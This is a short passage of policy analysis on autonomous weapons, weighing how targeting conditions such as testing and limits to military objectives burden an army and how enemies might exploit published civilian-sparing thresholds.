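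Some conditions would disadvantage an army more than others. Testing takes time and money, but an army also benefits from weapons that do not attack its own troops or waste ammunition on the wrong targets. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would disadvantage the army more, because it forbids autonomous attacks on infantry. The army could still attack infantry with piloted drones, artillery or last-mile autonomy, so its disadvantage would be greatest where jamming stopped piloted drones but not the enemy's autonomous ones.

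An opponent can also exploit the conditions. If a weapon spares people in civilian dress, fighters can dress as civilians, and if it breaks off an attack when civilians are near, fighters can stay close to them. Soldiers who obey the law already face both tactics, but they can change their methods without announcing it. A government that published its weapon's exact thresholds so that outsiders could check them would also help the enemy design a disguise. A limit on target types is safer to publish, since an enemy who learns that the weapon attacks only tanks can do little in response except hide their tanks or stop using them.
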